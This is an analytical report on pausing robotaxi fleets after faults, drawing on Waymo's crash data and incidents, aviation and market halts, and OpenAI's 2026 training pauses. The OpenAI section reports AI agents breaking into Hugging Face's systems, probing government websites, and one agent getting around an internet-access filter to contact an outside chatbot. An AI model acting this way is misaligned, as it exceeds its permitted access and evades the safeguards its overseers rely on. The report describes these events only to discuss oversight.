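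| | Sell early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10 percent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80 percent of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting results in about 520,000 more deaths than selling early. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and waiting never saved more lives in the long term, although in some scenarios the difference was small.

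RAND explains that the model calculates deaths from assumptions users supply about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, so its results aren't forecasts. An important assumption is that cars improve mainly by driving a lot, so launching later also delays improvement. The two policies result in similar numbers of deaths only if engineers can make the cars much safer without widespread deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

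Nobody was selling driverless cars to consumers in 2020, and Waymo has reported large safety gains with a few thousand taxis. In total, those taxis have driven less than 0.01 percent as many miles without a human driver as Americans drive in one year. More driving might still help, but these results weaken the claim that safety has to wait for mass adoption.

The model also compares policies decades apart, so it can't be used to decide whether to stop a fleet for a month. Kalra did not recommend launching at the first sign of an advantage. She worried that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two. A short pause that kept public trust could therefore save lives even by her reasoning. RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and states that he had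 no influence on the report.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

Kalra and Groves had to assume how safe the cars would be, but Waymo now has a long driving record. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

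| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

Waymo publishes its intervals as error bars on a chart. The intervals in the table are approximate, calculated in a similar way from Waymo's crash counts. The first is the widest because it is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Figures for individual cities can be much less certain. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none by chance.

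The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and estimates of local traffic. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because the police never hear about roughly 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82.

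Other choices are harder to test. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, which is fair if those are the drivers Waymo replaces, but a sober taxi driver in a new car would probably do better than that average. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and it combines results from many software releases. It also counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo car, so it misses those in which two other cars collide while avoiding a Waymo that stopped suddenly. The human figures also leave out such crashes, but this would favour Waymo if its cars stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do.

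### Checks from outside the company

Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their earlier results. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and found that collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most. The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed since the first paper, even though the fleet has now driven nearly 40 times as far.

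Peer reviewers check the method but don't recount the crashes. Waymo lets anyone download the data and links each crash to its report to NHTSA, so outsiders can recount the crashes, look for missing ones and check the arithmetic. They still depend on Waymo for the mileage.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on whether the police wrote a report. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used claims data from Swiss Re, a large reinsurer. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars. This is useful support, but Swiss Re worked with Waymo. Three of the six people who wrote its first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, also co-wrote the Waymo paper on 7.1 million miles.

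*Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses a method that doesn't require mileage data. If a fleet avoids junction crashes especially well, they should make up a smaller share of its remaining crashes. In Waymo's figures, junction crashes between vehicles account for about 39 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 8 percent of Waymo's. The paper examined driverless crashes reported by every company from 2021 to 2024 and found a pattern consistent with Waymo's results. The method can't show how often the cars crash, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still have far too many.

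### Why the number of crashes can mislead

Suppose a fleet has two crashes per million miles and drives 5 million miles a month, so it has 10 crashes a month. A year later, its crash rate has halved, but it drives 20 million miles a month and has 20 crashes. Monthly crashes have doubled even though each mile is safer, so raw totals can't show whether a fleet is driving worse or just driving more. For the same reason, Tesla's large share of the crash reports for driver assistance systems is weak evidence of a higher risk per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes that share more to the size of Tesla's fleet.

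*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates how accounting for miles driven can change the direction of a trend. The number of autonomous vehicle incidents rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell. Neither trend was statistically clear, and the mileage data covered only California, while the incidents came from several places.

Crash rates per mile can also mislead. That paper found 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles and compared this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But many human crashes involve two cars, so a count of crashes understates how often drivers are in one. Waymo calculates that in 2022 there were 1.9 crashes nationally per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The second figure is the right comparison for a single company's fleet. On the other hand, driverless car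 companies have to report even light scrapes, and 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph. Comparing injury crashes avoids most of this problem, which is a good reason to rely on them.

### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost as far as the 275 million miles in RAND's test-mileage study, but that figure assumed no deaths. Waymo reports deaths only as part of the category of serious injury or worse, and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

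Anywhere from none to all three of the crashes in that category were fatal. Three fatal crashes in 271 million miles would be about 1.1 per 100 million, close to the 2013 national death rate. If none were fatal, the cars are probably safer. There could be other fatal crashes, because Waymo marks a serious crash as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. According to Quartz (2026), analysts say the data are limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

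Waymo has some indirect evidence about deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This makes a reduction in deaths plausible, especially since Waymo's cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk. But human drivers had caused all the simulated crashes, so the simulations exclude deaths that only a machine would cause. The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars greatly reduce injuries on the streets where they operate and probably reduce deaths, though nobody can yet estimate well by how much.

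### The comparison with medical trials

Waymo writes that some medical professionals consider its safety record a public health breakthrough. One argument for this view compares the cars to a drug in a clinical trial. Doctors sometimes stop a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo. In the 1980s, the Physicians' Health Study, which gave about 22,000 American doctors either aspirin or a placebo, stopped its aspirin trial early after heart attacks fell by about 44 percent in the aspirin group. If driverless cars prevent four injury crashes in five, keeping people in ordinary cars looks rather like leaving them in the placebo group.

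The comparison is partly right, because people can act on good evidence before they have all of it. The aspirin study ended with too few cardiovascular deaths to show whether aspirin reduced them, but its result on heart attacks was still worth acting on. A lack of evidence on deaths therefore doesn't by itself justify keeping Waymo's cars off the road.

The comparison with the aspirin trial fails in other respects. Researchers assigned the doctors at random, so the two groups were alike, whereas Waymo has to adjust for differences between its trips and everyone else's. An independent committee usually watches a trial and applies rules that the researchers wrote beforehand. Waymo publishes some of its benchmarks in advance, which helps, but it is still assessing its own product. Its software also keeps changing, unlike an aspirin tablet.

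A treatment can also work in one group and not in another. In 2018 the ASPREE trial found that daily aspirin did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease in healthy older people and increased serious bleeding. Regulators recall a contaminated batch of a drug even if the drug saves thousands of lives, because patients can take a clean batch instead. Pausing to fix one fault in a fleet is more like recalling that batch than withdrawing the drug.

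### The Santa Monica collision

Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers in individual crashes. On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, one of its cars hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The empty Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and a remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child.

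Waymo claimed in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The 14 mph figure for a human driver comes from a model that Waymo's researchers built of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard. The gap between 14 and 6 mph is physically plausible. If both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared from 17 mph, reacting about a quarter of a second sooner explains the whole gap, and software can easily do that. However, The Robot Report pointed out that the claim was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

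Waymo's comparison also seems to assume that the human driver would have approached at the same speed. A parent who saw a line of cars dropping off children might have slowed down. Waymo's figures imply that, with the same braking, an attentive person driving at 12 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, and the Waymo could have stopped from that speed more easily.

The investigators are asking about that choice of speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone only about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB's preliminary account gives neither an impact speed nor a probable cause. The public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA includes the agency's questions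 but leaves the answers blank. Waymo may well be right that its car braked better than a person would have, but that wouldn't settle whether the car should have been driving more slowly.

### What a good average leaves out

A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still have a dangerous fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could pass stopped school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, since most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had it (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). In Austin, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

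This fault would barely change Waymo's crash average. At its recent mileage, the fleet has roughly 136 injury crashes a year, so one more child hit beside a school bus would raise the total by less than 1 percent. Parents would still reasonably want the company to fix the fault. For them, the useful comparison is between Waymo's cars with the fault and the same cars without it, rather than between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The average matters only if fixing the fault means taking the whole fleet off the road.

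Waymo's results may not transfer to other places. Its reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. Most of that difference comes from the human drivers, whose injury crash rate is nearly three times higher in San Francisco than in Los Angeles. None of the five areas covered gets much snow. The figures also don't cover other companies, such as Avride, whose cars crashed with trained operators on board.

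Another objection is that passengers get the benefits while other people bear the risks. Crash data weaken this objection. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. People outside the cars have gained at least as much as anyone else. But a human driver might not have hit the pedestrians in those 7 crashes, and the safety of strangers doesn't compensate them for their injuries. The figures also don't count patients in blocked ambulances.

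### What a one-month stop would cost

Waymo had driven about 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June, which is about 16.9 million miles a month. If the whole fleet stops for a month, the number of injury crashes it fails to prevent is roughly:

16.9 × (s × 3.77 − 0.67)

Here s is the share of those miles that people drive instead, and the other figures are the human and Waymo injury crash rates per million miles.

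| What replaces the rides | Extra injury crashes in a month |
|---|---|
| Average human drivers cover every mile | About 52 |
| Human drivers in recent cars cover every mile | About 40 |
| Average human drivers cover three-quarters of the miles | About 36 |
| Average human drivers cover half of the miles | About 21 |

The second row uses the Swiss Re results, which imply that recent cars have about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average. The last two rows assume that the other passengers add no risk by staying at home, walking or taking trains and buses. The stop would not increase injury crashes if human driving replaced only 18 percent of the miles, but that seems unlikely. In the first row, about three or four of the 52 crashes would cause serious injury or death, which is close to Waymo's estimate that it prevents one such crash every eight days.

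The effect of a stop depends heavily on location. Waymo drives about 5 million miles a month in each of its two California areas, but stopping for a month would lead to about 31 more injury crashes around San Francisco and only 8 more in Los Angeles, again assuming that average drivers replace every mile.

Given these numbers, stopping the whole fleet needs a strong justification. The fleet has about 11 injury crashes a month, so a month-long stop can't prevent more than that while it lasts, unless the cars have a hidden fault that is about to do much more damage. Suppose engineers use the month to find a correction that prevents one in ten of Waymo's injury crashes. At the current fleet size, the correction would take nearly four years to make up for the 52 crashes. In a fleet ten times larger, it would take less than five months, provided that the company stopped the cars before expanding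 the fleet. Both figures assume that the engineers couldn't have found the correction with the cars running.

A stop could still be worthwhile if there were evidence of a shared fault that might injure hundreds of people at once. If the fault had a 10 percent chance of causing 600 injury crashes, a month-long stop that was certain to remove the danger would prevent 60 crashes on average, slightly more than the stop itself would lead to.

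The effect of stopping only freeway driving is harder to estimate, because Waymo publishes no freeway crash rate and says it has driven too few miles there. This estimate assumes that a tenth of Waymo's miles are on freeways, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles there, and that Waymo's rate is 80 percent lower. The human rate is probably high, since it exceeds the 2013 national injury rate for all roads and freeways are usually safer per mile than streets. If people drive all the freeway miles instead, the stop leads to between one and two additional injury crashes a month. If Waymo carries the same passengers on ordinary streets and each trip becomes a fifth longer, it leads to about one.

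Even if these assumptions are wrong by a factor of five, a freeway stop would lead to at most about 7 additional injury crashes, compared with 52 for stopping all driving. Freeway crashes happen at higher speeds and can be more severe, so the number of crashes understates both the possible harm and the possible benefit of a freeway stop. If Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around roadworks, keeping them off freeways could prevent injuries from the first day.

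## What actual pauses have achieved

Even a pause that leads to few injuries is a poor choice if the same fault returns afterwards. Much of the recent evidence on this comes from Waymo, which had recurring faults around freeway roadworks, school buses and floods in 2025 and 2026 and stopped its cars to a different extent each time. Other cases come from China, aviation, financial markets and the AI company OpenAI. The table includes the school-bus case, in which the cars kept running, for comparison.

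| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Question asked | Return condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo on freeways, May 2026 | Seven cars entered closed lanes | Freeway driving | Why do the cars enter work zones? | Waymo's own judgement that it had dealt with the causes | Cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn |
| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Eleven more incidents | Driverless freeway trips | Do the corrections work? | In California, evidence that satisfies the DMV | No final fix by 30 November |
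| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Cars passed stopped buses | Nothing | Why do the cars move off? | None | Violations after the fix, but no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
| Waymo and floods, 2026 | A car drove into floodwater | Driving in some places and weather, then service in several cities | How can the cars avoid deep water? | Safer conditions, with a software remedy to follow | Cars entered flooded streets after the first limits |
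| China's robotaxis, 2026 | The Wuhan outage | New licences | How should fleets cope with a system failure? | The government's decision | The freeze ended in July, with a new standard on the way |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | A second crash | Every aircraft of the type | How can one bad sensor bring down an aircraft? | Regulators' approval of new software and training | No known repeat of the fault |
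| US share futures, 2010 | A rapid fall in prices | One futures contract | None | Five seconds | The contract recovered, but many shares kept falling |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | AI agents acted outside their limits | Parts of its training, then most work on its strongest models | Are the safeguards good enough? | OpenAI's own confidence in them | Another incident about three weeks after the first pause ended |

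### Waymo on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that the company restricted freeway driving that month. It kept the restriction in place until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them. News reports usually leave out this restriction and count only the two later freeway halts in 2026.

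On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the work zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had identified and fixed the root causes. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for an update that helped them recognise work zones, rank those zones above other freeway hazards and slow down when they might be inside one. The update also let remote staff do more to help a car that had driven into a work zone.

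Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the halt. The public return seems to have come later, since Holt (2026) reported it on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Waymo may have run the first trips without paying passengers, which would explain the gap.

The problem came back within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days up to the May halt. None of the 11 involved a collision or an injury.

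The update may have helped despite the similar totals. Waymo had more cars by the autumn and offered freeway rides in more places, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that it had expanded its California service area in August. The risk per freeway mile may have fallen considerably, but nobody outside the company can calculate it without the mileage. The incidents do show that the update had not solved the problem. The DMV made the same point when it told CBS News that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and corrective action.

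The sequence also suggests that Waymo may have been correcting each version of the problem as it appeared. In April the cars missed ramp signs, so the company gave them better information about closures. In May they drove between cones, so the company changed how the software ranked hazards. Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to "unusual circumstances", but roadworks vary so much that a large fleet will often encounter unusual layouts.

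California's order differs from the May halt mainly in who decides when the cars return. Waymo set its own condition in May and judged whether it had met it, while in November the DMV set the condition and will review Waymo's evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that rules adopted on 28 April allow the DMV to impose targeted restrictions like this one. When the DMV acted against Cruise in 2023, it suspended all the company's driverless permits, which is much more expensive than a freeway restriction for a company whose cars mostly drive on streets.

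The order took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November, so for six days riders and road workers had no official account of the danger. It also has no published pass mark, such as a number of work zones the cars must get through without error. According to Freedom Bunker, the highway patrol told reporters it had no communication with Waymo while its officers were blocking the car on Interstate 280. A direct line to the company would be a sensible addition to the return condition, since better software won't prevent every such encounter.

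Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Rivers writes that it applies to all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. The temporary remedy is to keep them off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one at the end of November. The other recall covers junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but then lost sight of the officer because something blocked its view. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, before filing it.

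At the autumn rate of 11 incidents in 40 days, an uncorrected fleet would average about three incidents every 11 days. By the rule of three, a fleet with a new correction would have to drive the same amount for 11 days without an incident to give good evidence that the rate had fallen at all, and for about 110 days to show a tenfold improvement. Even these figures are too low, because three of the incidents happened at the same closure and so provide less information than three separate ones. Rivers mentions no closed-lane incidents between the summer return and 1 October. If there were none, an official who assessed the June update in September could easily have declared it a success.

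### School buses: a correction without a stop

Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update that worked badly with an older feature. The company had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Its software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could now treat a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

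The first known violation was on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November without taking the cars off the road. The company counted 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November.

On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District asked Waymo to stop operating in the district while children were getting on and off buses, until the company had completed its updates and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. A district spokesperson said Waymo "refused to cease operations" during those hours (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin since the start of the school year.

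Austin asked for a pause limited to certain times and places, but no company could have met its condition for resuming. A better condition would have required the vehicles to encounter a set number of stopped buses without a violation, with a person at the wheel.

The stop might also have led to more injuries than it prevented. Suppose Waymo drives a million miles a month in Austin, a fifth of them during loading hours on school days. At the crash rates in Waymo's safety data, replacing all 200,000 of those miles with average human driving would add about 0.6 injury crashes a month. The 12 citations amount to about seven a month, so nearly one violation in eleven would have had to injure somebody for the stop to prevent as many injury crashes as it added, and none of the known violations did.

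However, a child hit beside a bus could easily die, so counting injury crashes understates the danger that worried the district. Waymo could also have offered a smaller measure than a stop, such as keeping its cars away from bus routes at those hours or making them wait whenever a school bus was stationary nearby. Because it refused and offered no alternative, the district had only the company's assurance that the update worked.

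That assurance was premature. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and then drove on after a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). If this account is right, the update could not have prevented the violation, because the car was following a person's mistaken answer, and a correction has to cover the remote staff too.

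Waymo's recall formally recorded a fix the company had already installed. NHTSA's November 2026 query into whether that fix worked covers 2,895 vehicles. The NTSB had opened its own investigation earlier in the year, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

Waymo's claim of no citations since March 2026, reported by The Straits Times, is stronger evidence than it may seem. Schools were open for roughly five months between the end of March and NHTSA's query, and at the earlier rate Waymo would have received about 35 citations. But a citation requires someone to record and report the violation, and the figure comes from Waymo. Still, it seems likely that the company's cars now behave much better around buses, and Waymo achieved that without pausing their operation. Meanwhile, children's safety depended for several more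 months on a fix that didn't fully work.

### Floods: keeping the cars away from the problem

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Head Topics places the incident in San Antonio, Texas.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by narrowing its operational design domain, adding weather-related limits and changing its maps to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. No car had to leave service, and the software would still slow down instead of stopping if it met deep water on a fast road. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, the permanent remedy was still under development, and the agency asked Waymo to describe it.

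The limits kept Waymo's cars out of floodwater only briefly. In May, the company suspended service in six cities. CBS News reports that it paused in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Waymo paused service again in November.

A restriction like this is quick and needs no new software, so it was a good first response. But it relies on a forecast. If it keeps cars away from 95 percent of flooded roads, a fleet that would otherwise encounter 200 of them in a storm season still encounters ten, and the software handles those no better than before. The company can suspend service across the whole city, but then it loses every trip, including those on roads that wouldn't flood.

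A company can also easily end a weather pause without learning anything, because the cars can return once the streets dry out, whether or not engineers have made progress. That is acceptable if the company treats storms as outside the conditions its cars are meant to handle, much as an airport closes a runway in a blizzard. It becomes a problem if each pause removes the pressure to finish a fix that would make the next one unnecessary.

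### China's freeze on new licences

China responded to the Wuhan outage of March 2026 with a freeze on new licences, which Semafor reported. The freeze stopped companies from expanding but let them keep running cars they already had permission for. It ended in July 2026.

A freeze on growth disrupts less than a full stop because existing passengers keep their rides. It also limits how many people a hidden fault can affect. For example, a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars growing by 10 percent a month would reach 1,464 cars in four months without a freeze. Limiting the fleet matters most for traffic jams, which get worse as the number of cars increases. But the original 1,000 cars still have the fault, so a freeze is a weak response to a danger that is already hurting people.

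China's new national standard may matter more than the freeze. Under the draft, every company's cars would have to cope on their own if they lost communications or remote help, even if that company's cars had never stopped on an elevated road. This requirement covers a whole class of failures, whereas a narrower rule might have required Baidu only to repair the server or connection that failed that evening.

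Whether the standard corrects the problem depends on how officials test cars against it. A car could meet the wording by pulling over on an empty test road, but 80 cars that lose their connection in evening traffic might have nowhere to pull over. Licensing resumed in July, so for some time at least, companies could expand before anyone had shown that large fleets could handle such a failure.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: flying on after the first crash

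The 737 MAX shows what can happen when officials know about a serious fault and let operation continue while engineers prepare a correction. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines tended to push the nose up further. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. It worked in four steps:

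1. A small vane on the side of the aircraft measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.
2. If the angle seemed too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could reverse this with switches on their control columns.
4. If the vane still showed a steep angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The aircraft had two of these vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a vane on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a false reading shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The crew counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

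On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for recognising the problem and switching off the motor that moved the stabiliser. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 3 December, an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The public learned of this estimate a year later, at a House transportation committee hearing. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said it assumed that 99 of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

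The projected fifteen crashes were spread over 30 to 45 years and a future fleet of nearly 5,000 aircraft, which works out to one crash every two or three years. About 350 aircraft were flying in December 2018, so at the same rate per aircraft they would have had one crash every 30 to 40 years, and the chance of a crash in the next 14 weeks would have been roughly 1 percent. Given that figure, an official could have decided not to ground the aircraft because the new software would arrive in time.

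A cruder estimate would have been more alarming. The MAX had entered service in May 2017 and had crashed once in its first 525 days. If that rate had simply continued, the chance of another crash in the next 97 days would have been about 17 percent:

1 − e^(−97/525) ≈ 0.17

The gap between 1 percent and 17 percent should have made officials question the assumption about pilots, even though one crash is very little evidence and the new instructions should have reduced the risk. They could have put ordinary crews in a simulator, given them the false reading and its alarms without warning, and counted how many recovered.

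On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after the same kind of false reading, killing 157 people. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the instructions required, but apparently couldn't move the stabiliser by hand at that speed. MCAS pushed the nose down again after power to the motor came back. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA followed on 13 March, after most other countries.

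The FAA lifted its order grounding the 737 MAX 20 months later, in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both vanes and to stay off if their readings disagreed. MCAS could now act only once for each steep-angle event, and pilots could always overcome it with the control column. Airlines also had to separate some wiring and train pilots in a simulator. Other regulators ran their own reviews, and the European authority didn't lift its grounding until January 2021.

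These changes did not depend on knowing why a vane might fail. A bird strike, a bad repair or a damaged cable could still produce a false reading, but one false reading could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. That is probably the main reason the correction lasted. An update that screened out only the readings from the Lion Air flight would have been quicker to write but much less useful.

The grounding did not make the MAX safe in every respect. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft with such panels until airlines had inspected them. The earlier 20-month review had little chance of catching this fault, because it dealt with flight-control software and ended before Boeing built the aircraft.

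Grounding an airliner is also easier to justify than stopping a safe fleet of robotaxis. Most passengers who couldn't fly on a MAX took another airliner, and airliners rarely crash. The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, but it put few travellers in greater danger. Stopping Waymo's cars would send many passengers back to human drivers. The case for keeping the MAX flying between its first crash and its second, which killed 157 people, was therefore mostly about money and inconvenience.

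### A five-second halt in 2010

On 6 May 2010, an automatic pause in trading worked. According to a report American market regulators published that September, a large investment firm had started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts on an index of 500 American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The programme set its pace by recent trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

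High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling programme sell faster. The contract's price fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

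At 2:45:28 pm, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange detected that further orders would move the price too far and halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and when trading resumed, the price stabilised and then started to rise.

The five-second halt helped because it broke the feedback between programs, which didn't require anyone to understand the cause. There was no time to investigate during the halt, and regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

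However, the pause covered only the futures contract. Prices of many individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a cent. That June, regulators began introducing automatic pauses for individual shares.

The later pauses had side effects. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and dealers found it harder to price funds that owned halted shares. If a robotaxi company programmed each car to stop whenever nearby cars stopped, each pause could similarly set off others. Automatic stops suit runaway interactions, such as trading loops or two weapons firing back at each other, as long as stopping is itself harmless.

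### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 concerned AI models that it was still training. In July, a large group of its AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks without a person directing each step) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

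On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, covering other training, evaluation and any use with tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to different events, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer, and reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

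OpenAI's pause resembles Waymo's halt in May. Each company stopped voluntarily, set its own condition for resuming and decided for itself when it had met that condition. After resuming, each had an incident similar to the one that prompted the pause. OpenAI's September incident involved a single agent and the company caught it, so it may partly reflect better monitoring. Outsiders can't easily tell, because they have no equivalent of a DMV review.

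Stopping robotaxis can lead to injuries within days, while pausing the training of an unreleased model mainly delays future benefits, although OpenAI also loses time to competitors. It therefore takes less evidence of danger to justify a pause in training, provided that rivals don't rush ahead with weaker precautions.

### Which features went with lasting correction

Boeing's correction to MCAS has been the most durable in these cases. Regulators grounded every aircraft with the fault, outsiders judged whether the correction worked, and engineers removed the reliance on a single sensor instead of preventing one particular false reading. Waymo's May halt also covered the relevant driving, but the company judged its own correction and the problem returned. California's order has brought in an outside reviewer, but it is too early to say whether the result will be better.

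Stopping was not always necessary. Waymo seems to have greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses while they kept running. A pause can also become permanent. General Motors gave up on its robotaxi business after Cruise's suspension, so nobody found out whether Cruise's corrected cars would have been safe at scale. Uber corrected the faults behind the Tempe crash, but then tested its cars at low speed on a one-mile loop, a much easier task than the one they had failed. Amazon suspended its drone deliveries because of the drones' altitude sensors. After deliveries resumed, its drones hit a crane, a hazard that work on the sensors would not have revealed.

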